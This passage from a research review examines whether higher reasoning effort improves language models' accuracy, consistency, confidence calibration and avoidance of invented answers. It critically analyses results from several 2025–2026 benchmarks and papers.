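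For the runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues also tried counting only the first or the last submission, which they consider closer to real use. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models reached correct answers and then abandoned them. Rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers, probably because an agent repairing software can test its code by running it, while a model answering a medical question can rely only on its own judgment. The researchers report that their scaling results held under all three scoring rules, and they advise evaluators to publish scores over a range of budgets.

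### Turning up the effort in a single model

Changing only a model's effort setting is a cleaner test, and several recent benchmarks show gains from higher effort. In *OccuBench* (2026), which simulates professional work, GPT-5.2 solved 54.7% of tasks with reasoning off and 82.2% at its highest effort level. Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 70.2% at low effort to 73.8% at max, but its low setting already included some reasoning. On the financial spreadsheets of *MBABench-2.0* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.9 at low effort, 88.3 at high and 90.1 at max, with one recorded attempt per task.

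The most encouraging result comes from *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which measures dependability by counting an episode as complete only if the agent finishes five tasks in a row. With more reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 20 episodes, up from 11, and 18 of 20 in a harder variant, up from 2. Its token use hardly changed because better reasoning led to fewer failed searches. Even with only 20 episodes per setting, differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

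*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a less favourable result for older models. It compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and o4-mini at lower and higher reasoning settings, and the higher setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. That count includes ties, so it doesn't mean that accuracy fell 21 times. If extra reasoning had no effect, about half of the comparisons would show an improvement by chance, and 15 of 36 is not far from that. The count also gives a large gain and a tiny loss the same weight.

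A higher average can hide losses on individual tasks, and Sun and colleagues point out that no user receives the average result. They found that agents at higher effort often failed some of the tasks they had solved at lower effort, even when they solved more tasks overall. In one comparison, this happened despite a net gain of 16 tasks.

Some of these losses would occur even if no task had become harder. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of success from 80% to 90% on each of 100 tasks, and the agent tries each task once at each effort setting. On average, 18 tasks will change from failure to success with extra effort, and 8 will change from success to failure. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that run-to-run variation can produce such reversals. Only repeated runs can show whether extra effort has made a particular task less dependable.

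Scores that stay flat as effort rises are also hard to interpret, because the tasks may be too easy to show a benefit. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 earned the same scores at all five effort levels on two software tasks, but it already had full marks at the default level. One task had seemed to leave room for improvement, with 29 of 31 operations passing, until the researchers traced both failures to faults in their own verifier. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), two agents used more tokens and wrote longer code as effort rose, but their performance appeared to improve on only some metrics.

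### Repeated runs and valid output

Two studies repeated their runs at different effort levels, and neither found that extra reasoning consistently made results steadier. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation*, Huang, Chew and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate what percentage of a set of requirements a software test script covered. They used 100 scripts, ran each configuration five times and compared the estimates with those of senior engineers. They also recorded how often the first attempt produced machine-readable output.

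| Model | Mean error, low to high effort (points) | Valid first attempts | Cost per 1,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.7 to 6.2 | 100% to 99.8% | $23.57 to $78.96 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 7.3 to 7.2 | 96.8% to 98.6% | $3.81 to $15.26 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 9.7 to 17.0 | 94.0% to 91.0% | $0.74 to $4.66 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 14.0 to 15.8 | 96.6% to 93.4% | $0.75 to $1.06 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16.8 to 18.8 | 93.8% to 85.4% | $0.45 to $0.63 |

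Huang and colleagues conclude that the effect of reasoning depends on the model family, helping GPT-5 and hurting the open-weight GPT-OSS models. But GPT-5 Nano's error grew by three quarters even though it belongs to the GPT-5 family, so a model's strength may matter more than its family. GPT-OSS 120B's loss of accuracy is well outside the variation between runs, while its drop in valid output is borderline.

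More reasoning effort also did not make the average error more repeatable. Its standard deviation across the five runs was 0.26 points for GPT-5 at both low and high effort, and it roughly doubled from low to high effort for GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano and GPT-OSS 20B. Five runs give only a rough estimate of spread, and verdicts on individual scripts could still change between runs even when the average is steady. GPT-4o Mini, which doesn't reason before answering, had an error of 6.1 points, matching GPT-5 at high effort, and cost $1.01 per thousand evaluations, about one seventy-eighth as much.

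In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested whether reasoning improves stock picking. They had three small models (DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) rank 100 US stocks on each of 241 trading days in 2024, then applied a fixed rule of buying the top ten and betting against the bottom ten. The models saw numerical data, news that named the companies, or news with the names removed.

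The effect of reasoning on invalid outputs varied by model and input. When GPT moved from no reasoning to low effort, its invalid outputs rose from 4 to 14 of 964 on numerical data, fell from 17 to 5 on news with names, and barely changed on news without names, so its total stayed about the same. Gemini's invalid outputs fell from 54 to 14 on news with names and from 44 to 20 on news without them. Gemini's result on news with names is strong, but GPT's changes are small and could plausibly be due to chance.

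GPT's low setting also involved very little reasoning. Dividing its reported reasoning tokens by the number of low-effort tasks gives roughly 90 tokens per task, and each task required scores for 25 stocks. The GPT results therefore provide little evidence about long reasoning.

None of the nine comparisons over the full year showed a reliable gain in returns. Chen and Wang ran the models three times on 48 of the dates to see whether the effects would repeat. With names removed from the news, low reasoning changed GPT's daily return by +5.8, −6.7 and −2.4 hundredths of a percentage point, so a single run could have suggested that reasoning either raised or lowered returns. DeepSeek's results were more consistent but worse. Low reasoning reduced its returns in all three repeats on the same kind of news, by an average of about nine hundredths of a percentage point a day.

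Stock returns are mostly noise, so a benefit from more reasoning effort was hard to find in this study. The study is more useful as a warning to testers that changing the effort can alter a model's decisions without improving them, and that a single run may suggest more effort helps when it hurts, or the reverse.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, a pattern known as inverse scaling. They tested nine reasoning models in two set-ups. In one, they asked for a particular amount of reasoning. In the other, they let the model decide how much to reason, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by reasoning length.

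Their simplest task mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 had almost perfect accuracy with little or no reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the distraction was mathematical, and to about 80% when it was code. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and did better on the code version when asked for more reasoning effort. When the question contained five mathematical distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. That drop did not appear when the researchers set the reasoning budget.

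Models also had trouble with questions that resembled familiar puzzles. One question is worded like the birthday paradox, a well-known probability puzzle, but asks only how many rooms there are. Models recognised the puzzle and tried to apply its elaborate solution. o3 did better when extra distractions made the resemblance harder to see.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation with actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Giving it examples of other students and their grades largely fixed this. Results for other models were mixed, and some improved with longer reasoning.

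The results of the two set-ups differed most clearly on logic puzzles. When the researchers requested different amounts of reasoning, the results were mixed. When the models chose their own length, Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1 were all less accurate in their longer answers. In the longest answers, the models often tested one hypothesis after another and second-guessed sound deductions.

These artificial tasks were designed to expose the problem, and Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. When a model chooses how long to reason, a long answer may result from confusion rather than cause it, since a run that starts badly takes longer to finish. That objection doesn't apply to the counting task, where Claude Opus 4 got worse as the researchers asked for more reasoning.

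### Long runs and inconsistent errors

A model can be wrong in the same way every time or in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by splitting a model's error into bias, which repeats from run to run, and variance, which does not. They call the share due to variance error-incoherence:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

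The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. Errors were more incoherent on questions that drew longer reasoning, but those questions were also harder. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared longer and shorter answers to the same advanced science questions. Answers above the median length had clearly higher incoherence but about the same accuracy. The researchers found a similar pattern in software repair when an agent took more actions than usual for a task.

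Deliberately increasing the reasoning budget had a different effect. Accuracy improved, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The change in incoherence was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short answers. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help models backtrack and correct errors, but they could not confirm this because the companies don't disclose how the budgets work.

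Incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise while a model improves. If bias² falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and variance stays at 0.10, total error halves but incoherence rises from 33% to 67%. The improved model's remaining mistakes differ more between runs, which helps a user who can ask again.

Both papers suggest that a high effort setting often helps, but that a run that is unusually long for its question may be a sign that the model is struggling. The papers share several researchers, so they are not fully independent. Someone who uses a model for the same kind of task every day could record how many tokens it normally uses and repeat or check the runs that go far beyond that.

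## Does longer reasoning make confidence more accurate?

A model's stated confidence is usually more accurate when it reasons before answering. When it reasons for even longer, some studies find further improvement, some find none, and others find growing overconfidence. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured. "Confidence" can be a rating the model states, the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer, or the range it gives around an estimate. In one study, it is the model's estimate of how confident people are.

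### Reasoning compared with no reasoning

The most favourable results come from Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six open-weight reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same four families. All the models had about 32 billion parameters and were tested on six sets of 1,000 questions. TriviaQA and NonambigQA test factual recall, and the other four sets contain harder multiple-choice questions. Each model rated its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)".

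The researchers counted 33 of 36 comparisons in which the reasoning model did better on every measure of confidence. The count appears to be 32 in their full tables, because R1-Distill-Qwen had a slightly higher calibration error than its counterpart on one set of mathematics questions. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen had a calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for Qwen2.5-Instruct. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 73% and 72%, so better answers cannot explain the gain. Qwen2.5-Instruct chose one of the two most confident phrases for more than 80% of the questions. R1-Distill-Qwen used more of the scale, though its stated confidence was rarely below 55%.

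Yoon and colleagues also interrupted models at eleven points in their reasoning and asked each time for an answer and a confidence rating. The reasoning models' ratings became steadily more accurate in nearly every case, while their answers improved only slightly. R1-Distill-Qwen's calibration error fell from 0.150 with no reasoning to 0.042 with full reasoning on TriviaQA, and from 0.359 to 0.195 on NonambigQA. Because the test compares each model with itself, differences in training cannot explain the gain.

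To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, the researchers had GPT-4.1 cut it down to the steps that supported the final answer. R1-Distill-Qwen's calibration error on TriviaQA then rose to 0.161, no better than with no reasoning. Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring alternatives and backtracking make the confidence ratings accurate. The model may also be rating whatever argument it is given, so that a one-sided argument produces a high rating. Removing only phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" made the model more overconfident, but its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better.

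When researchers forced models to continue by adding the word "Wait" at the end of their reasoning, calibration did not reliably improve. The researchers suspect the quality of the reasoning matters more than its quantity.

The size of the benefit also depends on how a model expresses its confidence. In another test, Yoon and colleagues asked models for a number between 0 and 1 instead of a phrase. The table shows the results on NonambigQA, the harder of the two factual datasets, with the non-reasoning model first in each pair.

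| Models | Calibration error, phrases | Calibration error, bare number | AUROC, bare number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.297, 0.195 | 0.374, 0.380 | 0.672, 0.770 |
| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | 0.246, 0.209 | 0.217, 0.306 | 0.702, 0.784 |
| EXAONE-3.5, EXAONE-Deep | 0.302, 0.288 | 0.357, 0.330 | 0.647, 0.796 |
| Qwen3 without and with thinking | 0.403, 0.226 | 0.379, 0.380 | 0.659, 0.725 |

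When models stated their confidence as bare numbers, reasoning lowered calibration error in only one of the four pairs but improved discrimination in all four. Reasoning seems to improve how well a model ranks its answers more reliably than it improves how accurately the model states its confidence. The 0.226 for Qwen3 may be wrong, because the main results list identical figures for Qwen3 with thinking and for QwQ, another model. Qwen3's improvement is probably real, though, since thinking also lowered its error from 0.370 to 0.246 in a separate test that used phrases without number ranges.

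### Long reasoning and hard questions

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the same model pairs and found the opposite result on factual questions. On the SimpleQA benchmark, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a calibration error of 0.702, against 0.623 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. SimpleQA is far harder than TriviaQA. R1-Distill-Qwen answered about 7% of its questions correctly, so its average stated confidence must have been roughly 77%.

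Part of the gap arises because Qwen2.5 declined many more questions, and the calculation leaves out declined questions. But on the factual questions both models attempted, the reasoning model was still worse, at 0.640 against 0.591. Zeng and colleagues asked for percentages, and Yoon and colleagues' results show little gain in calibration when models state numbers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) falls between the two studies, reporting only minor differences between reasoning and instruction-tuned models on short factual questions, including TriviaQA.

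Zeng and colleagues also find that reasoning models are better calibrated on mathematics and science questions, but in mathematics this is because accuracy rose while confidence stayed high. On competition problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a calibration error of 0.240 and an accuracy of 66%, against 0.752 and 10% for Qwen2.5. Adding the error to the accuracy gives a rough average confidence of 90% for the reasoning model and 85% for Qwen2.5. Discrimination also improved, from 0.695 to 0.813, which higher accuracy alone would not produce.

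Zeng and colleagues sorted answers to science questions by reasoning length. Accuracy and stated confidence were both lower for answers with longer reasoning. Calibration error stayed about the same up to 10,000 tokens and rose modestly beyond that for the smaller models.

This pattern doesn't show that length causes errors or overconfidence, because models reason longer on harder questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model always states 80% confidence. It spends 2,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 90% right, and spends 10,000 tokens on each hard question and gets 50% right. It is then underconfident by 10 points on its short answers and overconfident by 30 on its long ones. Now suppose that doubling the reasoning on every question raises accuracy to 92% on the easy ones and 60% on the hard ones. This cuts the overconfidence on hard questions to 20 points, but the long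 answers are still less accurate and more overconfident than the short ones.

The example exaggerates a real weakness. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence averaged 88% and varied too little with difficulty. On one task that allowed a generous margin of error, models stated 80.5% confidence and were right 92.0% of the time. Reasoning models stated confidence that matched their accuracy more closely. They also rounded less, and multiples of 5% made up 61.1% of their ratings, compared with 91.4% for other models.

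Yoon and colleagues avoided this problem by interrupting and extending the reasoning on the same questions. Other studies change the thinking budget or the effort setting.

### Guessing how confident experts are

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) varied the thinking budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash and concluded that longer reasoning makes calibration worse. Their test used reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which label many statements with the experts' confidence, from low to very high. The researchers hid the labels on 300 such statements and asked models to guess them, but did not ask the models to rate their own answers.

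"Overconfidence" in this study means that the guessed labels were higher on average than the experts' labels. As the reasoning budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens, the excess grew from 6% to 21.3%. It also grew, from 15.6% to 35.6% by 320 tokens, for 1,053 substances and exposures that experts had classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

The statements were the same at every budget, so their difficulty cannot explain the trend. Longer reasoning did lead this model to overrate scientific evidence, at least at first, but that is different from overrating its own answers. A model could guess "high" for a statement that experts labelled "medium" and still, if asked, report suitably low confidence in that guess. The budgets are also very small by current standards, since 384 tokens is only a few paragraphs.

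Accuracy on the climate statements did not follow a simple trend. It was 41.7% with no thinking, peaked at 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 statements, each figure has a margin of error of five to six points, so the early rise may be noise and the later fall is less certain than it looks.

In the study's other main finding, web search raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best reasoning model without search, from 48.7% to 89.3% of labels. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the test statements are sentences from published IPCC reports, which print the label in brackets at the end of each sentence, so a model that searches for a statement may find its label. The researchers did not test for this, for example by blocking the reports. A classifier trained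 on other statements from the same reports reached only 53.7%, so the jump to almost 90% seems more likely to come from finding the labels than from judging the evidence. The result shows that search can be very useful when the answer is in print, but it provides little evidence about calibration.

### Effort settings and ranges of uncertainty

Two 2026 studies varied the effort setting and asked models for numerical ranges. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as what percentage of people in Germany are extremely conscientious. For each question, the models gave an estimate and a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. The researchers ran the nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, at up to three effort levels.

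The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Across all the reasoning models, higher effort widened the ranges relative to the estimates but did not significantly change how often the ranges contained the true value. The choice of model mattered much more. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5's only 9.5%. Higher effort did improve some models' estimates. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium, then barely changed at high.

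Missing answers distort some of these comparisons. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model used up its 2,000-token budget before answering and gave no valid response to 89% of the questions. Its median error on the rest was 6%. At high effort, it answered every question, with a median error of 24%. The few questions it answered at low effort were probably easier, so the fourfold difference in error is not good evidence that extra reasoning made its estimates worse.

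Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the ranges with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses questions with known answers. For each of these questions, they divided the error of the estimate by the width of the model's range. They then chose a multiplier at least as large as about 95% of these ratios and used it to widen the ranges for new questions. The multipliers were typically between 2 and 5. By their formula, that makes the corrected ranges four to ten times as wide as the originals, although the paper describes the expansion as two to five times. The corrected ranges reflect the uncertainty of the estimates more accurately, but they may be too wide to be of much use for a decision.

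*QuantSightBench* (2026) asked models to forecast quantities as ranges and found that higher reasoning effort generally made the ranges both better calibrated and narrower, though GPT-5.1 gained very little. In a separate test at three target confidence levels, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all gave ranges that were too narrow, and the ranges fell further short of the target at 95% confidence than at 80%. Effort may have helped in this study but not in Hobor and colleagues' because the forecasting models had background information to reason about, while the models in the other study had to rely on what they remembered. Neither study tested this explanation.

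Hobor and colleagues also ran a small search experiment, which makes Lacombe and colleagues' result look even more as if it came from looking up answers. Hobor and colleagues had calculated their statistics from raw data, and the figures did not appear verbatim in published sources. Search made the estimates worse overall, improving them in only 39.8% of cases. It raised the median error by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2's estimates seemed to improve, but not significantly.

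Both effort studies predate GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited these newer models but did not vary their effort. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of at least 90%. On clean inputs, those answers had an average confidence of 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same inputs and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Severe overconfidence evidently still occurs in newer models, and it differs widely between developers.

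### Answering only above a threshold

Confidence is most useful when a system can decline to answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $L$ points and declining costs nothing, then answering is worthwhile when the chance $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

*Is That Your Final Answer?* (Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme, 2025) used three penalties for wrong answers. Under "Exam Odds", a wrong answer loses no points, so the model should always guess. Under "Jeopardy Odds", a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above 50%. Under "High-Stakes Odds", a wrong answer loses 20 points, and the threshold is just over 95%.

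In a worked example with invented numbers, one system answers all 30 questions and gets 18 right, while another answers only 15 and gets 14 right. The first wins under exam odds, 18 points to 14, but loses under Jeopardy odds, 6 to 13. Under high-stakes odds, the first scores −222 and the second −6, so a system that never answers beats both with 0.

Jurayj and colleagues tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-32B and s1-32B, on 30 competition mathematics problems with budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens. They enforced each budget by cutting the reasoning short or adding "Wait" to extend it. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, and accepted answers above a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

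More reasoning raised R1's average confidence in its correct answers, even as it found more of them. At the 0.95 threshold, the model gave few answers with small budgets, but these were very accurate. With larger budgets it gave more answers, and their accuracy sometimes fell. This drop doesn't mean the model got worse, since it was now attempting problems it had previously declined. Under Jeopardy odds, both models scored far higher with the 0.95 threshold than when they answered everything. R1 also pulled ahead of s1 at large budgets, a difference that accuracy alone would not show, since the two were about equal when wrong answers carried no penalty. With only 30 problems, though, the result is more a demonstration of the method than an estimate of its benefit.

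*ThinkJev* (2026) found that raw answer probabilities become more overconfident as reasoning gets longer, so a correction fitted at one thinking budget does not work at another. A model often settles on its answer during the reasoning, so it is almost certain of the answer's tokens by the time it writes them. A threshold of 0.95 on token probability therefore does not mean that 95% of the accepted answers will be right. A company that uses a confidence threshold should set it on graded examples from its own work and reset it whenever it changes the effort level.

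Stated confidence is the main alternative for customers who cannot see token probabilities. Agreement between repeated answers is another, but it requires extra runs. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that, in reasoning models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons, which is close to a tie. It also found that stated confidence is a better guide to whether a model will commit to an answer than to whether the answer is correct. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) hypothesizes that longer reasoning might inflate stated confidence by making the model's argument more consistent with itself.

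### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-supported answer, and unjustified confidence costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ as well and subtracted the Brier score from the reward:

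$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one with full confidence earns −1. With a confidence of 0.5, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25.

A model gains nothing under this reward by choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is $q = p$, which gives an expected reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the model always does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score, another standard way to grade forecasts, doesn't guarantee this. With it, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn about −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a certainly wrong answer stated with zero confidence.

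Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on these questions and six other benchmarks.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA AUROC | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, calibration error |
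|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward was right 63% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.37, and its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that always stated 100% confidence would have the same figures. The Brier reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On other tasks, it halved the base model's error, but the remaining error was still large, averaging 0.21. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

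These results seem to conflict with those of Zeng and colleagues, who found that models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning were usually better calibrated. Their models were larger, with at least 14 billion parameters, and most had first been trained on examples of long reasoning. Yoon and colleagues also found that the calibration advantage of reasoning models grows with size. Results from a 7-billion-parameter model may therefore make ordinary reinforcement learning look worse for calibration than it is in larger models.

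Other groups have had similar success with small models. In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using a Brier-type term for a quarter of the total reward. Reliability improved by 42.4% on their own measure, with similar accuracy. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after calibration training, a model expressed low confidence when making most of its errors, and its reasoning was no less accurate. For a buyer, this improvement is cheaper than longer reasoning because the developer pays for most of it once, during training.

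A developer also has to decide whether the model should state its confidence before or after reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a rating given before reasoning estimates whether the model can solve the question at all, while one given afterwards estimates whether a particular answer is right. It recommends a separate training target for each. A rating given beforehand could help a system decide whether long reasoning is worth the extra compute, but it cannot account for mistakes the model later makes while reasoning.

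## Does longer reasoning reduce invented answers?

Longer reasoning reduces hallucinations (plausible but false statements) when a model has the information it needs and must work something out. When the information is missing, longer reasoning does not reliably lead the model to say so. Training models to reason also seems to reduce abstention, meaning that they answer more questions they should decline.

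### Missing facts and missing steps

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that never learned one cannot work it out from other facts, however long it reasons.

DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answering two or three in each of ten trials. Models process text as tokens, such as "D/EEP/SEE/K", rather than single letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. The model already had the information it needed to answer and only needed to work through the intermediate steps.

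For facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for a base model, which has learned from a large body of text but has had no further training as an assistant:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's statements that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is how often its probabilities fail to separate true statements from false ones in an even mixture. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, and $\delta$ is a calibration term that is usually small. For a birthday the model never saw, $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is close to 1/2, so the first term is close to 1. The second term is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The model will therefore be wrong almost every time it names a date.

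A model could avoid inventing answers by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models rarely do so because of how developers and benchmarks grade them.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Jurayj and colleagues call this kind of scoring "Exam Odds", and under it a model should always guess.

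They propose adding penalties for wrong answers to existing benchmarks and stating in each question how confident a model should be before it answers.

The usual training reward for reasoning models creates the same incentive to guess, and longer reasoning doesn't change it. If the reasoning fails to produce the answer, guessing still has a higher expected score than not answering.

The argument is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues did not test it by training a model under different rules. They also put most of the responsibility on public benchmarks. However, three of the four authors list OpenAI as their affiliation, and a developer can change its own training rewards without waiting for benchmarks to change, as Damani and colleagues did with their confidence reward.

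### Questions about simulated worlds

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) built the *HalluWorld* tests so that software with a complete record of the true state can check each answer automatically. They count any answer that contradicts that record as a hallucination, so their figures include miscounting and miscalculation as well as invented facts.

The benchmark has three parts. The first has 839 questions about gridworlds, which are small maps with rooms, keys, doors, fire and rising water. The questions cover which objects are present, how many there are, where they are or what will happen next. Sometimes the right answer is that the evidence doesn't settle the question. The second part covers chess positions and sequences of moves. The third has 529 questions about long logs of computer commands from an older agent's attempts at software tasks.

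| Test | Model | Errors without thinking | Errors with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | GPT-5.5 | 4.8% | 4.8% (high effort) |
| Gridworld | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2% | 8.1% (max) |
| Chess | GPT-5.5 | 48.3% | 0.3% (medium) |
| Chess | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.7% | 19.8% (medium) |
| Command logs | GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 3.4% (high) |
| Command logs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.8% | 13.8% (max) |

On their own, the gridworld results are weak evidence that thinking is useless or slightly harmful. Liu and colleagues give no error bars for them, and Sonnet's increase of 0.9 points could easily be due to chance. If the 839 questions were independent, the difference would have a standard error of roughly 1.3 points.

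Sonnet's results on causal questions, which ask what an action will lead to, are harder to dismiss. Its error rate was 19.7% without thinking and between 24.0% and 27.1% at all four thinking levels. Claude Opus 4.6's error rate rose from 20.1% to 25.2%. Liu and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent intermediate states. However, GPT-5.5's error rate stayed near 25% at every setting.

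GPT-5.5 got 47% of the yes-or-no questions about a visible chess board wrong without thinking, barely better than guessing, and none wrong with thinking. Part of the gap may come from the test's token limits, since models had only 256 tokens for an answer and up to 16,000 more if they could think.

On the command logs, reasoning reduced most kinds of error but not overclaiming. GPT-5.5's error rate on the 104 questions that test whether a model claims more than the log supports was 19% without reasoning and between 16% and 23% with it. On all the other questions together, its error rate fell from about 12% to 2%. At medium effort, 24 of its roughly 31 errors were on the overclaiming questions.

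### Names of things that do not exist

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested models on more than 60,000 invented names. They made the names by recombining parts of real ones, producing terms such as "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a text collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. They asked the models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it arose. A judge model decided whether each response abstained, and any response that didn't was counted as a hallucination.

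The models that Jung and Gonen classed as reasoning models generally invented answers more often than the standard models. When asked where a non-existent term came from, GPT-OSS-20B at low effort invented an answer 73% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model did so 59% of the time. Four of the six standard models did so less than 13% of the time.

These models differ in much more than reasoning, though. Gemma 3 12B, a standard model, invented an answer 85% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model that the paper lists separately among proprietary systems, did so 16% of the time.

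Among runs that reached a final answer, GPT-OSS-20B's rate of invented answers fell from low to medium effort on all eight combinations of question and name type. On the question of where terms came from, for example, it fell from 73% to 44%. But about 75% of the medium-effort runs on that question ended without a final answer, often because the reasoning exceeded the token limit. The rate across all those runs would be 11% if none of the unfinished ones had led to an invention, and 86% if all of them had. At high effort, so few runs finished that Jung and Gonen reported no rates.

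The experiment therefore gives no sign that a larger budget causes more invented answers, and only weak evidence that it causes fewer. Jung and Gonen suggest that thinking may help models recall what they have learned. That could help with obscure facts, but not with questions about things that don't exist, because there is nothing to recall about them.

The wording of the question mattered a great deal. At low effort, GPT-OSS-20B wrongly confirmed only 4% of the fake terms when asked whether they existed, but it gave a place of origin for 73% when asked where they came from. Asking first whether something exists is a check that takes little compute.

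### Reasoning training and thinking time

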